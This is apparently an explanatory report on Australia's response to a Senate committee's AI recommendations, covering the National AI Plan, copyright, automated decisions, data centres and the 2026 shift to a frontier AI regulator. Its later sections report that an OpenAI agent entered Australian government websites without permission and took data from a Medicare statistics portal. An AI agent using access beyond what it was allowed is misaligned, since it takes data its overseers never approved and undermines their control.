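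The government had already agreed to these proposals, so the committee was mainly urging it to carry them out. The Attorney-General's Department told the senators that it had not yet comprehensively audited automated decision-making in the federal government. McGrath and Reynolds wanted to wait for the department's consultation before taking a final position.

### Building an Australian AI industry

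In Recommendation 4, the committee called for more government support for "sovereign AI capability", broadly the country's ability to meet its own AI needs without relying on others. It preferred to support specialised models and applications built on top of other companies' models, and did not want the government to back a general-purpose model of its own. Figures from CSIRO, the national science agency, in the Parliament of Australia's *Developing the AI industry in Australia* help explain why. The servers for a model like those behind ChatGPT would cost about A$563 million and the total would probably approach A$1 billion, while adapting an existing model would cost about A$100 million. Anton van den Hengel, who chaired the Kingston AI Group, argued that the main benefit of building a language model would be the infrastructure and industry that came with it.

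This may conflict with Recommendation 3. The guardrails would also apply to companies that adapt AI, so an Australian company that adapted an overseas language model for use by farmers, for example, might take on the duties of a developer of high-risk AI.

### What the Greens and Pocock wanted

Shoebridge found it "a little disappointing" that the committee had not recommended an overarching strategy. He argued that its focus on high-risk AI neglected everyday uses, which also carry some risk. The Greens called for a national AI strategy covering investment, the workforce and the environment. They also wanted regulatory guidance to stop companies from unfairly using creative workers' contracts to claim rights over a person's voice or likeness. Many of these contracts predate generative AI.

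The Greens went well beyond the majority on automated decisions. They would allow a system to decide without human intervention only where the people affected would be better off. A computer might then be able to grant a welfare payment but not refuse one. This would be a strong safeguard against another Robodebt, but the test needs to specify what "better off" is compared with. For example, an applicant might prefer an instant refusal to waiting six months for the same answer.

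The Greens were also more specific about data centres than Recommendation 13, a general call for a "coordinated, holistic approach" to AI infrastructure. In the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on the environment*, the committee cited estimates that data centres accounted for around 5 per cent of Australia's energy use and might reach 15 per cent by 2030. The Greens wanted new building standards, incentives to use renewable energy, water recycling, and benchmarks for energy and water use. In May 2026, they announced a new Senate inquiry in *Greens secure parliamentary inquiry into AI data centres* (2026). Its terms of reference, listed in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026), include how well existing regulation manages the growth of data centres.

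Pocock supported all of the committee's recommendations but wanted some to go "further, faster". He asked the government to prioritise a bill on the mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period. This timetable was very tight because the government had not yet chosen between its three options. He also wanted funding for a national AI safety centre in the next budget, and repeated his call for a ban on AI in election material.

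Pocock wanted an urgent bill to strengthen the prohibitions on copyright infringement and clarify how copyright law applies to generative AI. He also wanted the government to fund more enforcement and a register of copyright works. Copyright in Australia arises automatically, so creators would not need the register to gain protection, but it could help them prove ownership and help developers find out whom to pay.

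## What has the government done with the recommendations?

In December 2025 the government chose to rely on existing laws rather than introduce the AI Act that the committee wanted, and it confirmed that choice in its April 2026 reply to the committee. Later in 2026 it changed direction and announced compulsory standards for the companies that build the most capable models, with a regulator to enforce them.

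### From guardrails to the National AI Plan

In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, sounded committed to new rules. "Australians want stronger protections on AI," he said in a release from the Australian Government (2024), adding "we've listened". Labor won the election of 3 May 2025 with a larger majority, so a change of government does not explain what happened next. But Husic left the cabinet, and Tim Ayres, who had helped to set up the Senate committee, took over the industry portfolio.

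In an interim report on data and digital technology in August 2025, the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had finished reviewing existing laws for gaps. The Commission thought AI-specific rules should be a last resort, for harms that neither existing laws nor new technology-neutral ones could deal with. McGrath and Reynolds, whose side had since lost the election, had made a similar argument in their dissenting report.

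The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, aiming to attract investment, build local capability, spread the benefits of AI and keep Australians safe. The plan's chapter on regulation, *Keep Australians safe*, committed the government to "update and introduce targeted laws where needed". The government argued that this would let it respond quickly to new risks and keep the rules proportionate. The plan kept existing laws as the foundation and included no economy-wide AI Act or compulsory guardrails.

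Targeted changes can be quick where a law already covers the field, as with the 2024 amendment on sexual deepfakes. But the government itself had concluded in January 2024 that existing laws did too little to prevent harm before it occurred. Relying on those laws did not solve that problem, and it was also slow, since several of the reforms ministers were counting on were still unfinished a year later.

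The government replaced the proposed guardrails with voluntary guidance. It had issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard alongside the proposals paper in 2024, and in October 2025 its National AI Centre released *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which comes with editable policy templates for businesses.

### The formal response

The Senate asks governments to respond to committee reports within three months, so the response to this one was due in late February 2025. The government tabled it in the House of Representatives on 1 April 2026, more than a year late. The election explains only some of the delay, because the response came eleven months after it.

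The Australian Government had already settled the main question in the National AI Plan, and its response largely restated the plan. It sorted the recommendations into seven themes, such as "AI safety and regulation", and listed its activities under each without accepting or rejecting any recommendation individually. It grouped Recommendations 1 to 3 with four others, and the text under that theme does not mention a new AI Act, a definition of high-risk AI or the ten guardrails, so readers have to infer that the government rejected Recommendation 1.

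The government also understated how much the Coalition had said about the interim report. It wrote that the Coalition had commented on all 13 final recommendations but only one interim recommendation, when McGrath and Reynolds had addressed all five interim recommendations in their dissent of October 2024. The officials who drafted the response probably worked from the senators' second dissent, which lists only the fifth of those recommendations.

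By early December 2026 the outcomes were as follows:

| No. | Recommendation | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | New AI Act for the whole economy | No such Act; narrower standards planned for frontier companies and large data centres |
| 2 | Define high-risk AI | No legal definition |
| 3 | Treat general-purpose models as high-risk | No, but the planned standards would cover frontier developers |
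| 4 | Support Australian AI capability | Mostly existing programs, plus a new funding round |
| 5 | Treat AI that affects rights at work as high-risk | No; talks with employers and unions instead |
| 6 | Extend work health and safety law to AI risks | Part of a wider review of that law |
| 7 | Consult on further workplace rules | Under way |
| 8 | Keep consulting creative workers | Under way |
| 9 | Make developers disclose, license and pay for training material | No new duty, but no new copyright exception for developers either |
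| 10 | Consult urgently on payment for AI outputs | Talks on licensing, but not specifically on outputs |
| 11 | Privacy Act proposals on automated decisions | Partly done |
| 12 | Robodebt proposals on automated decisions | Accepted but unfinished |
| 13 | Coordinate AI infrastructure | Voluntary principles at first, then plans for legal duties |

### A safety institute with a small budget

The clearest new commitment was the Australian AI Safety Institute, which Ayres (2025) announced in November 2025. The majority report had not asked for it, but Pocock and Good Ancestors had wanted something much like it. The institute is meant to test frontier models, advise ministers and regulators on where the law is falling behind, and work with similar institutes abroad, but it is not a regulator.

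The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, or about A$7.5 million a year, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, compared this with about A$11 million a year in Singapore and A$50 million over five years in Canada. Britain set aside around A$460 million for its institute in its 2025 spending review. OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. An institute can test a developer's models on a smaller budget than the developer's, but it has to compete with developers for staff. As of July 2026, the Australian institute had only recently appointed a general manager (Fraser, 2026).

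### Copyright

In an important win for creators, the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception to copyright law in October 2025. The exception, which the Productivity Commission had raised that August, would have let developers copy works to train AI without permission.

Refusing an exception leaves the law unchanged. It does not require developers to reveal which works they used, as Recommendation 9 would have, so authors still have trouble finding out whether they have a claim. The Attorney-General's Department has been consulting a group of creative, media and technology representatives on licensing, on how copyright applies to AI-generated material, and on a possible small claims forum for minor infringements. A cheaper forum would help only writers who already know that a company copied their books.

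In July 2026 ministers Albanese, Ayres and Charlton went further in *AI in Australia's interests*, saying that no company should train AI on Australian creative works "without the artist's control". They did not explain how the law would ensure this, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin described copyright reform as unresolved in *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026).

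### Automated decisions

Recommendation 11 came closest to becoming law. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they largely automate that significantly affect people's rights or interests, and what kinds of personal information they use in making them. The committee can't take much credit for this, because the bill was already before Parliament when the committee reported, and it passed the same week.

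The change is also weaker than what the committee wanted. A bank's privacy policy might now say that software assesses loan applications, but it would not tell rejected applicants why the software turned them down. The committee had also complained that nobody has time to read privacy policies. Its proposed right to ask for meaningful information would have dealt with both problems. The government is still considering that right as part of its work on automated decisions in government services, but if the right applies only to those services, it will not help the bank's customers.

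The government has been slow to act on Recommendation 12, which concerns the Robodebt royal commission's proposals. In April 2026 the Attorney-General's Department was still developing the legal framework for automated decisions in government services, after public consultations, roundtables and meetings with agencies. In July, three years after the royal commission reported, ministers listed the framework among their AI safety priorities, as Fraser noted.

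### Work

The government responded to the recommendations on work with talks and reviews rather than new duties. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body for workplace safety, is considering AI in a review of the model safety laws. According to the Australian Government, a forum of government, employers and unions has chosen AI safety at work as one of its five priorities. This is a fair start on Recommendation 7, in which the committee asked for consultation, but it does not yet help workers whose employers use AI to set shifts or rank staff for redundancy.

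The response gave reasons for not hurrying, based on work by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency. The agency found that only 4 per cent of the workforce was in occupations with high exposure to automation, and it did not expect the largest effects for at least a decade. But it based its analysis on the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Newer models can do much more, so the forecast is a poor guide to the coming decade. The forecast also concerns job losses, whereas Recommendations 5 and 6 were mainly about how employers treat the staff they keep.

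### Elections

The interim report's most urgent request was for voluntary codes on labelling AI content before the 2025 election. The National AI Centre published a guide to labelling such content in December 2025, seven months after the election, and wrote it for businesses rather than political parties.

The government had tried to go further than voluntary codes. Its electoral communications bill of November 2024 would have banned inaccurate and misleading election material and required a statement on material altered with AI or other digital technology. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election. Ministers had already abandoned their separate bill on online misinformation. The committee had tied its third interim recommendation to these two failed projects.

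A government taskforce on electoral integrity later assessed that AI had not interfered with the running of the 2025 election and probably had not affected Australians' trust in the results. This is reassuring about the count and the polling places, but it doesn't rule out that deepfakes changed some votes. The government is waiting for a parliamentary committee on electoral matters to finish its inquiry before considering new laws.

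### Industry and data centres

In response to Recommendation 4, the government listed funding, most of which it had already committed. The list includes A$1 billion for critical technologies, including AI, through its National Reconstruction Fund, and A$362 million in targeted research grants. The new item was an "AI Accelerator", which will fund partnerships between businesses and researchers in 2026 and 2027. Like the committee, the government favoured specialised products for fields such as health and farming over an Australian large language model.

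The government's policy on data centres changed more. In April 2026 the government was working with the states on voluntary principles for investors, but by July it wanted legal duties. Operators of large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full share of connection costs, cut their power use when the grid is under strain, and use water as efficiently as possible. The Greens had asked for efficiency standards in 2024, when the majority report called only for coordination.

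### The change of course in 2026

The data-centre duties were the main part of the "Australian Standards for AI", a wider plan that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 15 July 2026. The government expected to legislate the standards early in 2027. It also created an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department to coordinate their design, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Days after the announcement, ministers promised a second round of privacy reform and a digital duty of care that would make AI companies build in safety from the start.

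So the government had returned to compulsory rules before it knew of any breach by an AI agent. But the July announcement was mainly about infrastructure, and it listed safety after energy and water among the requirements operators would have to meet.

OpenAI told the government in September that one of its agents, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, had entered Australian government websites without permission. On 18 June it had taken information from a public-facing portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the information has since become public and that it was unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident "completely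 unacceptable".

The new joint committee on AI, which Parliament set up in August, questioned OpenAI in public, which the Senate committee never did. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of such incidents. He also said staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to, which suggests that the June breach happened during training. The AI researcher Toby Walsh thought the committee members had been too gentle. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam later demanded to know why Walsh had not sent them harder questions.

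On 12 October the joint committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that it wanted independent experts stationed inside leading AI companies. The committee also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. These proposals went well beyond what the two Coalition senators had accepted in 2024, even though the committee was bipartisan and Duniam had a leading role in it. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter.

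On 10 November Albanese announced the regulator. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the planned law would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The regulator could impose "significant penalties", but the government did not give amounts.

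The same day, the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach and accepted them all, though some commit it to less than that suggests. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Accepting it commits the government only to considering the idea. Albanese's announcement was firmer because it made notification part of the planned law.

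The review also suggested changes to criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that one option was a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". This would help because prosecutors usually have to show that a person intended an act or was reckless about it, and with an autonomous agent there may be no such person.

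Outsiders can't judge how well the evidence supports these proposals because the government kept the review's findings secret, apparently on national security grounds. Services Australia, which runs the portal, was one of the reviewers.

### How the new scheme compares with Recommendations 1 to 3

The November scheme is compulsory and would come with a new law, but it is much narrower than the Act the Senate committee recommended.

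| | Recommendations 1 to 3 | Scheme of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI in any field | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| What triggers a duty | A high-risk use, or a general-purpose model | Developing frontier models; an incident triggers a report |
| Who enforces it | Not specified | A new AI safety regulator, with the AI Safety Institute assessing models |

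The committee's approach would have required employers who use the program that ranks job applicants, and the program's vendor, to test it, keep records and give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result. The November scheme would put no duties on the employers or the vendor. If the vendor built the program on a frontier model, that model's developer would have duties, but these concern security and dangerous behaviour, not whether the program discriminates against women.

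For frontier models, the new scheme is the better design in some respects. It avoids awkwardly putting every general-purpose model on a list of high-risk uses. It also covers incidents like the Medicare breach, which a test based on uses could easily miss because nobody had put OpenAI's agent to a high-risk use in Australia. The ten guardrails required companies to keep records and test their systems, but did not focus on promptly reporting problems to the government.

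Government documents describe frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. That standard rises whenever a better model comes out, so a company with last year's best model might not know whether the law still applied to it. The scheme's reach is also uncertain. If a foreign developer with no business in Australia released an agent that broke into an Australian website, a regulator for companies "operating in Australia" might have little power over the developer.

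Much would also depend on the AI Safety Institute, whose budget the government set before giving it the job of assessing frontier models for a regulator. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wanted the government to set skill requirements for people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked where those people were in the plan.

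The joint committee's final report in late November made more than 40 recommendations, including support for the regulator. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee also wanted creators to be paid when companies train models on their work, penalties for companies that do not comply, and earlier consultation with workers before AI arrives in a workplace. The Senate committee had made similar requests two years before. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the joint committee supported training frontier models in Australia and reserving some computing capacity for domestic use. Technology executives quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* said the report was a solid start if the government acted on it.

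In a 69-page dissent, Pocock accused Labor and the Coalition of putting foreign AI companies ahead of Australians. The senator asked for a 5 per cent levy on data-centre revenue and a pause on all data-centre approvals until strict rules were in place. Pocock also said that Australia "must not become the copyright equivalent of the Cayman Islands." In 2024 the senator had wanted an urgent bill to strengthen copyright law. According to CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, Pocock now wanted the government to leave the law alone and enforce it, presumably because any new bill seemed more likely to help developers than creators.
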